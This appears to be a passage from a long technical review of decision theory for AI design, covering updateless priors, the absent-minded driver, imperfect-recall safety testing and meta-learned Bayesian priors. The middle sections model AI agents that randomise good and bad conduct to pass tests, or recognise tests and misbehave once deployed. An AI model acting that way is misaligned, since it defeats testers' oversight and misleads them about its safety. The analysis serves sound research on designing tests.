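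But the correction also weakens the comparison with the AI, which had something definite to find out. Marklund and colleagues assume that a designer could specify her own preferences correctly given enough time, so she is uncertain about them only because she has not finished working them out. An AI that estimates people's prior could likewise be finishing that work for them. But there may be no definite answer to which prior people ought to endorse, and different people may endorse different priors on reflection. If half of them settled on P₁ and half on P₂, the AI would have nothing left to discover, and the designer would need a bargain or a vote.

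The imaginary critic has a more general objection, which is that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. He cites work by the philosopher Ben Levinstein showing that an agent which rates possible beliefs by their usefulness for its later decisions tends to rate its own highest. Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. She then defers to him by the rule

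P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = y) = y

so that if she learns that Bob puts the chance of rain at 80%, she does the same.

The critic answers that this is ordinary learning and needs no separate procedure for changing priors. That is a good answer for an updating agent if Alice can represent everything Bob might believe, but Demski doubts she can if Bob's beliefs are as extensive as hers. An updateless agent has a further difficulty, because whatever it treats as ordinary evidence doesn't change its original weights, and nosy hypotheses can then stop it from acting on what it has learned.

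Demski still needs to say what makes a prior correct. He suggests that a coin is fair if its toss naturally belongs to a series that comes up heads about half the time and has no pattern the agent could exploit. This works for coins but is harder to apply to a question that arises only once, such as whether the project is dangerous. A commenter thought that we should work out what our priors should be through philosophy rather than learning. Macé's team had already allowed for that, since their open-minded agents may revise a prior after reflecting on how to set one, as well as after thinking of a new possibility.

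In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that, under broad conditions, an agent gains in expectation by refining its values before acting. For example, someone might value an act at 50, then notice that she could do it in two ways, worth 60 and 40, and that she would have been equally likely to do either. She can now choose the better one, which is worth 10 more than her original estimate.

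Their proof assumes that the agent doesn't expect reflection to raise or lower its valuation of the act, so it doesn't cover someone who suspects that her beliefs are too optimistic. The proof also concerns "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses". It supports thinking longer about P₁ and P₂ before launching anything, but it doesn't establish whether the candidate people reject should keep some influence afterwards.

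### When people can trust the AI they build

*Understanding Trust* proves that updateless agents need not want to modify themselves. It also defines trust in a way that applies to both people and AI. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other agent when given the chance. Demski and his co-authors list a human's trust in an AI among four uses of such results, and suggest that it may matter more than an AI's trust in its own later versions. The question is whether people who built an AI according to some proposal would have reason to wish it were different.

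A useful theorem should not require people to predict everything the AI will do, since an AI that predictable would be of little use to them. One of the paper's results partly meets this condition. It concerns Dai's first algorithm, which picks each output separately. The result assumes that the earlier agent knows the later one will follow the algorithm, but not which acts it will choose. The earlier agent must also estimate the value of the later choice at least as highly as if it had worked out the best act itself. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

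All the theorems evaluate the earlier and later decisions using a single probability distribution, so they do not cover Demski's original problem, in which people have one prior and may install another in the AI. If people's own prior were P₁ and they installed the even mixture in the AI, they would very much want to modify the AI before it launched the project.

A critic raised a related worry about relying on the AI to decide as its makers would. A person deciding how to program an AI probably chooses much as other people do, while a superintelligence making the same choice a thousand years later may choose as other superintelligences do. The two decisions could then be evidence about different things, even if the person and the AI choose the same act. Demski agreed that his results need an assumption that rules this out. He thinks the assumption is reasonable because it amounts to saying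 that outcomes depend on an agent's policy and not on how the agent arrived at it.

### Whether it is safe to update on the prior

Martín Soto objects that nobody can know in advance which updates are safe. Demski hopes to separate discoveries about which beliefs one endorses from facts such as how a coin landed. He thinks an AI should act on the former but sometimes ignore the latter. Soto sees no reason why other agents should respect that boundary, since what an AI endorses is also a fact about the world, and someone could punish the AI for responding to it.

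In the plain version of the rainbow example, following the evidence is worth 45 more than always making rainbows. If a predictor fines AIs whose conduct depends on what they learn about people, following the evidence is better only if the expected fine is below 45. To estimate it, the designer needs beliefs about which predictors exist, and those beliefs are part of the prior she was trying to choose.

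Demski is willing to assume there are no such punishers when he proves theorems, provided the resulting theory copes reasonably well if there are some. He also thinks an agent facing many similar decisions can update in some and not in others, and so get some of the benefit of each. Soto replies that each decision still forces a choice between the two. He would rather study the priors people actually have and the environment they live in, because he expects no general rule to work everywhere.

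## The absent-minded driver, and AI agents tested in simulation

In most of the cases so far, a designer and her agent disagreed because the agent had learned something or they had different priors. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man who disagrees with his own plan even though his goals have not changed and he has seen only what he expected to see.

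The absent-minded driver is in a bar late at night, planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he ends up at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, he can't keep notes, and when he reaches one exit he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

Since he can't plan different acts for the two exits, a plan without randomness gives him 0 if he always exits and 1 if he always continues. Suppose instead that he continues with probability p at any exit he comes to. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

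V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25. Randomizing helps only because he may face the same choice twice on one trip without knowing it. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that if this can never happen, some plan without randomness does at least as well as any other.

### The calculation at an exit

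Suppose first that he can't randomize and has planned to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1. He therefore wants to abandon his plan, even though he already knew in the bar that he would reach an exit.

Randomizing does not remove the problem. Let a be his probability of being at the first exit. If he assumes that whatever p he now picks will apply at every exit from here on, he expects

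a · (4p − 3p²) + (1 − a) · (4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = (7a − 3)/6a, or at p = 0 if that is negative. The result matches the original plan only if he is certain that he is at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein think such certainty unreasonable. They call his beliefs consistent if they match the proportions he would find over many trips. In 300 trips with p = 2/3, he comes to the first exit 300 times and to the second 200 times, so a should be 0.6. The best p then appears to be 1/3, which he expects to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to 2/3.

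A driver who acts on this calculation at both exits averages 1 per trip, while his plan would have averaged 4/3. The calculation counts the second exit twice, because the term for the first exit already includes what happens if he drives on, and the term for the second exit includes it again.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations but that there is no paradox. On their view, a driver at an exit chooses only what he does there and treats what he does at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he is at the first exit, continuing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 and exiting is worth 0. If he is at the second, continuing is worth 1 and exiting is worth 4. If the probability that he is at the first exit is a = 0.6, continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1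 = 1.6 and exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. He is indifferent between them, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

### Beliefs about place as part of the design

A designer who programs a car to have the same memory as the driver can calculate V(p) without considering which exit the car is at, because she is not on the road, but the car may have to consider it. If she knows the payoffs when she builds the car, she can install p = 2/3. Otherwise, she has to install a way of choosing, which may include a rule for self-locating beliefs, meaning beliefs about where one is in a known situation.

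Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, discuss two such rules. "Thirding" counts visits, as in the 0.6 above. "Halving" leaves each possible trip with the probability it had in the bar and, if a trip passes two exits, divides that probability equally between them. With p = 2/3, a halver gives the first exit a probability of 2/3. (The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, a related puzzle about memory loss in which the two rules give a probability of 1/3 and 1/2.)

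The table shows the rate of continuing at which each kind of driver would settle, meaning that he expects to use that rate and sees no gain in changing it. A causal driver treats his choice as affecting only the exit he is at, and his beliefs about which exit that is stay fixed whatever rate he considers. An evidential driver treats his choice as a sign of what he does at both exits, including one he may already have passed, so his beliefs about where he is change with the rate he considers.

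| Beliefs | Decision theory | Rate of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | Causal | 67% | 1.33 |
| Thirding | Evidential | 53% | 1.28 |
| Halving | Causal | 74% | 1.32 |
| Halving | Evidential | 67% | 1.33 |

The designer therefore has to choose the beliefs and the decision theory together. She can choose by ex ante value, which favours thirding for a causal agent and halving for an evidential one. Accuracy alone doesn't determine the choice, because thirding is accurate when scored per visit and halving is accurate when scored per trip.

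An agent using either of these pairs always accepts the best plan, but it may also accept worse ones. In one game from the 2023 paper, an agent that can't remember whether it has already moved earns 5 if it goes left and then right. A causal thirder that expects to stop immediately every time earns nothing, but it sees no point in changing a single move, because one move can't earn the 5. An evidential halver would notice that choosing left or right by a coin toss is worth 5/4, because it imagines changing both moves together.

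### When new beliefs can repair causal decision theory

The LessWrong article *Absent-minded driver dilemma* points out that the driver's two choices match because of his poor memory, with no predictor involved. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the same method works when there is a predictor. Their perfect predictor, which a causal agent may suspect is simulating it, is an easier case than a predictor that is right 75% of the time.

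In this model, the predictor tosses a coin. After heads, she fills the opaque box at random. After tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. The agent might be the real one after heads, the real one after tails, or the simulation. A thirder gives each possibility a probability of 1/3, while a halver gives the simulation 1/4.

With $1,000 in the transparent box, both the causal thirder and the causal halver take only the opaque box. If the transparent box instead holds $400,000, taking only the opaque box is worth $750,000 ex ante and taking both is worth $650,000. For the causal thirder, taking only the opaque box is better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000, or about $67,000, so it follows the best policy. The causal halver calculates the difference as 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000, so it takes both boxes. The two agents have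 the same evidence and the same causal theory, but the halver's beliefs about where it is cost it $100,000 in expectation.

In the general version, the agent chooses a policy, possibly a randomized one, and other parts of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, respond to it. These are called dependants. A "dependence function" gives the dependant's probability of each act for every policy the agent might have. For a causal agent with given self-locating beliefs, Cooper and colleagues count a policy as acceptable if the agent, expecting to follow it, sees no better act at the moment of choice.

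Their first positive result covers dependants that behave as if they ran a fixed number of simulations of the agent, observed one act from each and applied some rule to those acts. A dependant fits this description exactly when its dependence function can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients. A causal agent that uses thirding over itself and all the simulations then accepts the ex ante optimal policy. If the function is only continuous, simulations can approximate it arbitrarily closely, and the best policies of the approximate problems approach those of the real one.

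Another result does not require simulations. If the dependence function is differentiable, the agent can weight its credence in being a dependant by how strongly that dependant responds to small changes in the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues call this "Generalised Generalised Thirding". They prove that a causal agent with these beliefs accepts a policy exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise the policy's ex ante value at a positive rate. The best policy always passes this test, because otherwise a small shift would improve it.

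Some bad policies also pass. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoff is the sum of 3 if Theodora cooperates and 2 if Dorothea defects. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority five times in six, and otherwise did the opposite. There would then be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea thinks she is probably a simulation.

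| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Ex ante value | Acceptable to her? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 36% | 1.68 | Yes |
| About 88% | 2.19 | Yes |
| 100% | 2.08 | No |

The middle policy is the worst she could have, but she sees no gain from any single change. So a designer who gives a causal agent these beliefs makes it possible for the agent to follow the best policy, but doesn't ensure that it will.

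The method also has limits. It requires the dependants to randomize independently each time they act, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption can't be dropped. It also doesn't work for every dependence function that jumps. Suppose a predictor pays $1,000 only to agents whose chance of going left is exactly one half, and going left pays $1. The best policy is to go left exactly half the time. A causal agent will accept this policy only if left and right look equally good, so it would need to believe that it might be inside the prediction and that going right there is worth just enough to offset the dollar. Those beliefs would fail if going right paid the dollar instead, and Cooper and colleagues don't let self-locating beliefs depend on the payoffs. They prove that in at least one problem with a jump, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes a causal agent accept the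 best policy. A theory is reasonable in their sense if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, thinks that its choice affects what that copy does, and gives no credence to positions that can't arise.

### A test the agent cannot distinguish from deployment

An AI agent can easily be in the driver's position, because a developer can run the same system many times from the same starting state, with no run remembering another. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models safety testing this way. A tester may simulate the agent up to n times in a row, with a fixed probability of running each further test. In each simulation, the agent acts well or badly by the tester's standards. A bad act in a simulation ends the game, and by default the agent then gets 0. An agent that passes is deployed, and gets γ for acting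 well or β for acting badly. The agent cannot tell a test from deployment, so it acts well with the same probability, g, in both.

Take the case where every test is certain to happen, good conduct in deployment pays 1 and bad conduct pays 3. With one test, the agent reaches deployment with probability g, so its policy is worth

V(g) = g · [g · 1 + (1 − g) · 3] = 3g − 2g²

This value is highest at g = 3/4, where it equals 1.125. With two tests, the value is g² · (3 − 2g) = 3g² − 2g³. Its slope, 6g(1 − g), is positive for g between 0 and 1, so the agent does best by always behaving well, which gives a value of 1.

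| Rate of good conduct | Value with one test | Value with two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 1.125 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

If n tests are certain to take place, the best rate of good conduct is nβ/((n + 1)(β − γ)), or 1 if that is larger than 1. Always behaving well is therefore best if bad conduct is worth at most n + 1 times as much as good conduct. If it were worth ten times as much, the tester would need nine tests.

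The agent's self-locating beliefs matter here as they did for the driver. A causal thirder that behaves well 75% of the time faces the test once and deployment 0.75 times on average, so its credence in being tested is 4/7. At that credence it is indifferent between the two acts and keeps following the best policy. Its designer could instead give it a fixed credence.

| Credence in being tested | Rate of good conduct | Ex ante value to the agent | Chance of bad conduct in deployment |
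|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 25% |
| 57% (4/7) | 75% | 1.125 | 19% |
| Above 67% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

An agent that is too sure it has been deployed misbehaves in the test, so it is never deployed. If it is instead too sure that it is being tested, it behaves perfectly, which lowers its own payoff by 0.125 but is what the tester wants. So which beliefs count as well designed depends on whether we score the agent by its own payoffs or by the tester's.

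Uncertain tests leave room for worse conduct. In the 2026 paper's small example, good conduct pays 1, bad conduct pays 10, and the tester runs each of at most two tests with probability 4/5. If she decides afresh before each test, the value of the agent's policy is

V(g) = (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) · (10 − 9g)

The best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which has an expected payoff of 2.43. Always misbehaving has an expected payoff of only 2, because one agent in five is never tested, but a causal thirder also accepts that policy. Under it, the thirder assigns probability 0.8 to being in a test. Behaving well once would gain it 2 in a test, because it would then have a one-in-five chance of deployment without a second test, and would lose it 9 in deployment. The expected change is therefore 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 9 = −0.2.

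### Finding the best policy in larger problems

Tewolde and colleagues generated 61 problems to test how well algorithms find good policies when such calculations are too long to do by hand. Some are simulation tests with several kinds of scenario and several rounds of deployment. Others resemble the game Battleship, except that the agent must forget every miss. These model a medical system that isn't allowed to keep data about unsuitable patients. The rest are randomly generated. Finding the ex ante optimum is NP-hard in general, so most of the algorithms look only for policies that a causal thirder would accept.

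Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the optimum if it finishes, finished on 28% of the problems. The other methods start from a policy and improve it step by step. Gradient descent changes the policy in the direction that raises its value fastest. Regret matching gives each act a probability in proportion to how much better that act would have done so far. The four versions of regret matching each equalled the best value any method found in 70% to 74% of the problems, compared with 44% for gradient descent, and they were often much faster. On the simulation tests, gradient descent and regret matching reached the same values, and where Gurobi finished, those values were optimal. In one test with 34,000 possible positions, Gurobi took an hour and 42 minutes and regret matching took about three seconds.

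Good results on these problems don't guarantee good results on others. Tewolde and colleagues also construct problems in which gradient descent, regret matching or both end far below the optimum. Even in the small example above, if the rate of good conduct starts below about 2%, gradient descent with small steps will reduce it to 0.

### What a tester can gain

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) identify two separate benefits of such tests in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*. A test screens out misaligned agents that misbehave in it, and it disciplines those that pass, because misbehaving often would make them too likely to fail. With one test in the 1-and-3 example, a quarter of misaligned agents fail, and those that pass behave well three quarters of the time.

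Chen and colleagues consider a more hostile agent, which would rather not be deployed than behave well. It gets −1 for good conduct in deployment, R for bad conduct and 0 if it is not deployed. The tester gets G for good conduct and −1 for bad. Deployment is worthwhile for the agent only if it behaves well at most R/(R + 1) of the time, and for the tester only if it does so at least 1/(G + 1) of the time. If R is 3 and G is 1, these limits are 75% and 50%, so both can gain. If R is instead 1/2, the agent's limit is 33%, below the tester's 50%, so the best she can do is screen it out. Given enough tests and the power to commit in advance to a deployment rule, she can come as close as she likes to her best result in either case. When R is 3, for example, she might deploy any agent that behaved well in just under 75% of a long series of tests.

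Without that commitment, the tester can still screen but loses the extra benefit of discipline. Once the tests are over, she would gain by deploying an agent that behaves well 60% of the time, so a threat to reject it is not credible. She is then like the informed designers in earlier cases, who would have done better to keep to a rule they made before they had the information.

### If the agent can tell

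All of this assumes that the agent cannot tell a test from deployment. If it always can, it behaves well in every test and badly afterwards. In the 1-and-3 example it gets 3, and Chen and colleagues call the test worthless. Tewolde and colleagues mention the real case of Volkswagen, which was found in 2015 to have fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests.

Partial recognition also does damage. Suppose that at each stage the agent has some chance of noticing for certain whether it is in the test or in deployment, and otherwise has no clue. With one test, its best policy gives these results:

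| Chance of noticing | Good conduct when unsure | Passes the test | Misbehaves once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 20% | 81% | 85% | 35% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 100% | Never unsure | 100% | 100% |

As the agent gets better at recognizing whether it is being tested or deployed, its test results improve and its conduct in deployment gets worse. A tester who sees the pass rate rise from 75% to 85% might conclude that the agent has become safer. A second test would reduce misconduct in the second row from 35% to 20%, but more tests would not reduce it below 20%, because the agent misbehaves whenever it notices that it has been deployed. Chen and colleagues reach a more hopeful result for their hostile agent. If it receives only noisy signals about where it is, a tester who can commit to a rule and run enough tests can screen it out almost perfectly.

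An agent may also mistake deployment for a test, as some language-model agents have done. This model assumes that the agent wants to pass tests, so the mistake only makes it behave better.

Agents can sometimes tell from a simulation's design that they are real. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), two AI agents watch a simulation of themselves playing a Prisoner's Dilemma before they play it. If the simulated agents are not shown a simulation, any agent that sees one knows that it is itself real, and defects. The remedy is to show the simulated agents a simulation too, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that no simulation is shown and the chain stops. Each agent then has only a 1% chance of being real, however many simulations it has seen.

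Suppose each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3, and both agents defect once they have seen a defection. An agent that defects first gains 1 if it is real and loses 1 if it is simulated, an average loss of 0.98, so both cooperate. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one, so it also has the drawbacks of repeated games. For example, one agent can threaten to defect forever unless the other lets itself be exploited at every tenth level.

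## Agents trained across many bandit and prediction tasks

The designer of the absent-minded car could write the car's rate of continuing, or a rule for its beliefs, directly into the software. A trained neural network can end up acting as if it had a prior even though its developer wrote no beliefs into it. It gets this prior from the training distribution, the mix of tasks it was trained on.

### How the training works

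In memory-based meta-learning, a developer trains one agent on many short tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Suppose each task is to predict the tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. Training repeats four steps.

1. The training program draws a task at random, which here means picking the coin's bias.
2. The agent works through an episode of, say, 20 tosses. Before each toss it gives a probability of heads, and afterwards it stores something about the result in its memory.
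3. The program scores the whole episode. The usual score for predictions is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, added up over the tosses.
4. The program adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and clears the memory.

After enough episodes, the developer freezes the weights. From then on, the agent learns only through its memory, which starts empty in every episode. The same steps work for bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines ("arms") with unknown average payouts. The score is then the total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

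### Why the agent acts as if it had a prior

The agent never sees the coin's bias, so it has to make the same prediction in every episode that begins with the same flips. If the program draws the bias uniformly between 0 and 1, about 250 of every 1,000 episodes begin with three heads, and about 200 of those 250 continue with a fourth. The agent's loss on the fourth flip in those 250 episodes is lowest if it predicts heads with probability 200/250, or 0.80. A Bayesian whose prior was the training distribution would make the same prediction.

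In general, let p(θ) be how often the program draws task θ, and let h be what the agent has observed so far. The prediction for the next observation x that minimizes the average loss is

π(x | h) = Σ_θ p(θ | h) · p(x | θ)

This is the Bayesian prediction with p(θ) as the prior, though nobody has programmed Bayes' theorem into the network. Similarly, in bandit tasks, the agent's average reward over the training tasks is the ex ante value of its policy, with the training distribution as the prior, so an agent that maximizes this average follows the best policy under that prior. As long as nobody predicts the agent, an updating agent with the same prior would do equally well.

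For coins, statisticians often use a family of priors called Beta(α, β), in which α and β work like imaginary heads and tails. The Bayesian probability of heads is then

(α + heads so far) / (α + β + tosses so far)

If every bias is drawn equally often, the distribution is Beta(1,1), which gives a probability of 4/5 = 0.80 for heads on the next toss after three heads in three tosses. If the developer instead trains the same kind of network on nearly fair coins, with biases drawn from Beta(10,10) and so mostly between 30% and 70%, the network predicts 13/23, or about 0.57, after the same three heads.

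### An early test

A real agent will match the Bayesian agent only if its network can represent the best policy and training finds it. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether trained agents do match it on 14 kinds of task simple enough to calculate the exact Bayesian answer. In ten, the agent predicted coin tosses, draws from three categories, or numbers from exponential and normal distributions. The other four were two-armed bandits. For each kind of task, the researchers trained ten networks and compared them with the exact Bayesian agent over 500 episodes of 20 steps each.

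For predictions, they summed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and Bayesian agents' probabilities over the steps of each episode. This divergence is zero only if the probabilities match. For bandits, they compared rewards, because several policies can be equally good. On both measures, the trained agents were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones. Networks with different random initial weights behaved differently early in training but later converged on the same behaviour.

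Mikulik and colleagues also compared the trained networks' memory with that of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian coin predictor needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. Translating a trained network's memory into such counts preserved its predictions very well, but translating counts into network memory sometimes failed. They suspect that the networks store more than they need, for example by recording heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states. Two to four dimensions captured 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks' memory, but this is weak evidence that they store what a Bayesian agent would, since the same number of dimensions captured 93% to 98% in untrained networks.

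The match depended on having enough memory, and agents that could see only the last few steps did much worse on some tasks. Mikulik and colleagues also warn that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to implement the best policy, or training may not find it. Later researchers have often built on the result anyway. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) assume that a well-trained sequence model makes exact Bayesian predictions, and use its predictions to reward another agent for exploring.

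### When there are few training tasks

A developer can train an agent on only a limited number of tasks, so the prior that training installs could be either the list of training tasks or the wider distribution from which she drew them.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict numbers from up to 16 examples. Each task had its own eight hidden coefficients, drawn from a normal distribution. With up to about 64 training tasks, a network behaved like a Bayesian who is certain that the coefficients are those of one of the training tasks. It did as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones.

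With more tasks, the networks began to depart from that narrow prior. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more data on the same tasks made the network rely more on the list. Above the threshold, more data brought the network closer to a Bayesian who considers every set of coefficients possible, and it solved new tasks almost as well as possible. These networks did slightly worse on their training tasks than a Bayesian with the narrow prior would have, so they generalized only because they had not fully minimized the training loss.

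Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two kinds of behaviour in three settings, one of which involved drawing balls from urns with unknown contents. They model a network's predictions as a weighted average of the predictions of a "memorizing" Bayesian, whose prior is the list of training tasks, and a "generalizing" one, whose prior is the wider distribution of tasks. The memorizer fits the training data better but is more complex when the list is long, and training favours simple solutions at first. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks therefore generalized early in training and memorized later.

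The length of training can therefore change the prior an agent learns, even if the tasks stay the same. Suppose a developer trains on only three coins, which land heads 40%, 50% and 60% of the time. After seeing three heads in three flips, a memorizer predicts a 54% chance of heads on the next flip. A generalizer might predict 80% or 57%, depending on which wider distribution of coins it had inferred.

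### What a wrong prior costs

When the agent trained on every bias equally is tested on nearly fair coins, its log loss over 20 tosses is on average about 0.50 higher than that of an agent trained on such coins, so it typically gives the actual sequence about 61% as much probability. When the agent trained on nearly fair coins is tested on coins of every bias, the extra loss is about 1.13, and it typically gives the actual sequence 32% as much probability as an agent trained on those coins. The broad prior adds less loss when it is wrong because a few tosses are enough to change its predictions.

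In bandit tasks, a wrong prior also affects what the agent does. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give a bound on the cost for Thompson sampling. An agent that uses this method draws one possible task from its current beliefs at each step and takes the act that would be best in that task. Let H be the number of steps and B the largest possible difference in average payout between two arms. Let ε be the total variation distance between the true prior and the installed one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The expected loss from using the wrong prior is then at most

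2 · H² · ε · B

The proof has three steps. First, the gap between the two sets of beliefs at any step is at most 2ε, on average over the data a correctly informed agent would see. A surprising observation can widen the gap, but such observations are rare. Second, the two agents' choices therefore differ with probability at most 2ε at each step, so the probability that they differ at some point in the episode is at most 2Hε. Third, once their choices have differed, the misinformed agent can lose at most B per step, or HB in all.

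Simchowitz and colleagues mention a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a visitor leaves. If it makes ten recommendations and each can earn one click, a prior that is off by 0.1% loses at most 0.2 clicks per visitor. The bound rises to 2 clicks at 1% and to 10 at 5%, where it is uninformative because the site can't lose more than 10 clicks anyway. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about a quarter of the bound, so in the worst case the loss does grow with H².

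The theorem doesn't cover the agent that meta-training is meant to produce, which always takes the act with the highest expected value, because a tiny change in belief can switch that agent from one arm to another. A simpler argument bounds its loss. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, changing the prior by ε changes the ex ante value of any fixed policy by at most Hε. A policy that is best under the installed prior can therefore fall short of the truly best policy by at most 2Hε. For the news site with a prior that is off by 1%, this bound is 0.2 clicks, compared with 2 for Thompson sampling.

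Simchowitz and colleagues also ran simulations, including one in which agents had ten pulls on six arms. The payouts of the first three arms tended to be high or low together, as did those of the last three. An agent that wrongly treated the arms as independent soon fell behind agents that estimated the prior from earlier episodes. An agent that estimated only the average payouts levelled off well below the agent with the correct prior, but one that also estimated the correlations came close to the correct-prior agent after 5,000 episodes of exploration.

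Another simulation had 16 possible tasks and 20 arms, four of which gave low rewards but helped reveal which task the agent was in. Thompson sampling never pulled those four arms, even with the correct prior, because none of them is the best arm in any task. An agent that looked one step ahead pulled one of them first, and with the correct prior it did much better than every version of Thompson sampling. A correct prior therefore doesn't ensure good performance if the decision procedure ignores the value of information.

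### When experience corrects the prior

The next table shows the probability of heads that three Bayesian predictors give for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, if exactly 90% of the flips they observe are heads.

| Tosses seen | Prior: every bias equally likely | Prior: nearly fair coins | Prior: only 40%, 50% and 60% coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
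| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Experience corrects the first two priors, though the second takes much longer. It can't correct the third, which rules out the real coin. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves, under some technical conditions, that a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate on the true task if the training distribution gives that task positive probability. The training distribution also affects how fast this happens. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) studies training on a mixture of task types. In its model, uncertainty about the task type shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, leaving only the difficulty of the task itself.

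These results are about learners that receive examples whatever they do. A bandit agent, however, sees only the payouts of the arms it pulls, so a wrong prior can keep it from collecting the evidence that would correct it. Suppose one arm always pays 0.5, and the other always pays 1 in good tasks and 0 in bad ones. With 20 steps, trying the second arm is worthwhile if the chance of a good task is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. An agent whose training tasks were good only 2% of the time never tries it. If half the real tasks are good, the agent earns 10 per episode when it could have averaged 14.75. It never learns of the mistake from its own experience, even though its prior allowed for good tasks.

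Even mistakes that the agent corrects through experience return in the next episode, because its memory starts empty. The agent trained on nearly fair coins incurs its average of 1.13 on every new coin. The developer could retrain it or give it information from earlier tasks. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) studies learners that first see several related datasets, infer the prior those datasets share and apply it to a new task. Such a learner still has an installed prior over possible priors, and it can encounter tasks whose prior is outside the range it was trained on.

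### Whose forecast the training tasks express

If a developer draws training tasks at the rates she expects in deployment, the installed prior matches her beliefs when she built the agent. But she often chooses tasks for other reasons, such as teaching the agent quickly or making sure it never does very badly, and then the prior may not match her beliefs. Testing the agent on more tasks from the same source won't reveal a mismatch, because it scores the agent by its installed prior.

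In unsupervised environment design, a "teacher" program chooses the tasks, or levels, on which a "student" agent trains. The teacher often aims to maximize the student's regret, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the student's score. It therefore avoids unsolvable levels and levels the student has mastered. If the teacher and student reach an equilibrium, the student's regret on its worst level is as low as possible.

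*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this goes wrong. The student must navigate up to eight rooms and then eat an apple or a banana, without knowing which is right. The apple earns a reward of 3 if it is right and the banana earns 10, and the apple is right in 70% of real levels. Always choosing the banana has an expected reward of 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, compared with 2.1 for the apple. The apple is the better choice only if it is right more than 10/13 (about 77%) of the time.

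In equilibrium, a teacher that controls which fruit is right would make the apple right in 10/13 of levels, the share at which the student is indifferent between its choices. This share depends only on the payoffs of 3 and 10, not on how often the apple is right in real levels, so it isn't anybody's forecast. To minimize its worst-case regret, the student would choose the apple 3/13 of the time. That policy earns about 2.79 if the apple is right 70% of the time, which is close to the best possible. If the apple is right 95% of the time, the policy earns only 1.04, while always choosing the apple would earn 2.85.

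In the experiment, training never settled at an equilibrium. The teacher kept switching which fruit was usually right, and the student did worse than one trained on random levels. When Jiang and colleagues fixed the apple's share at 70% and let the teacher control only the rooms, the student learned to solve more complicated layouts and to choose the banana.

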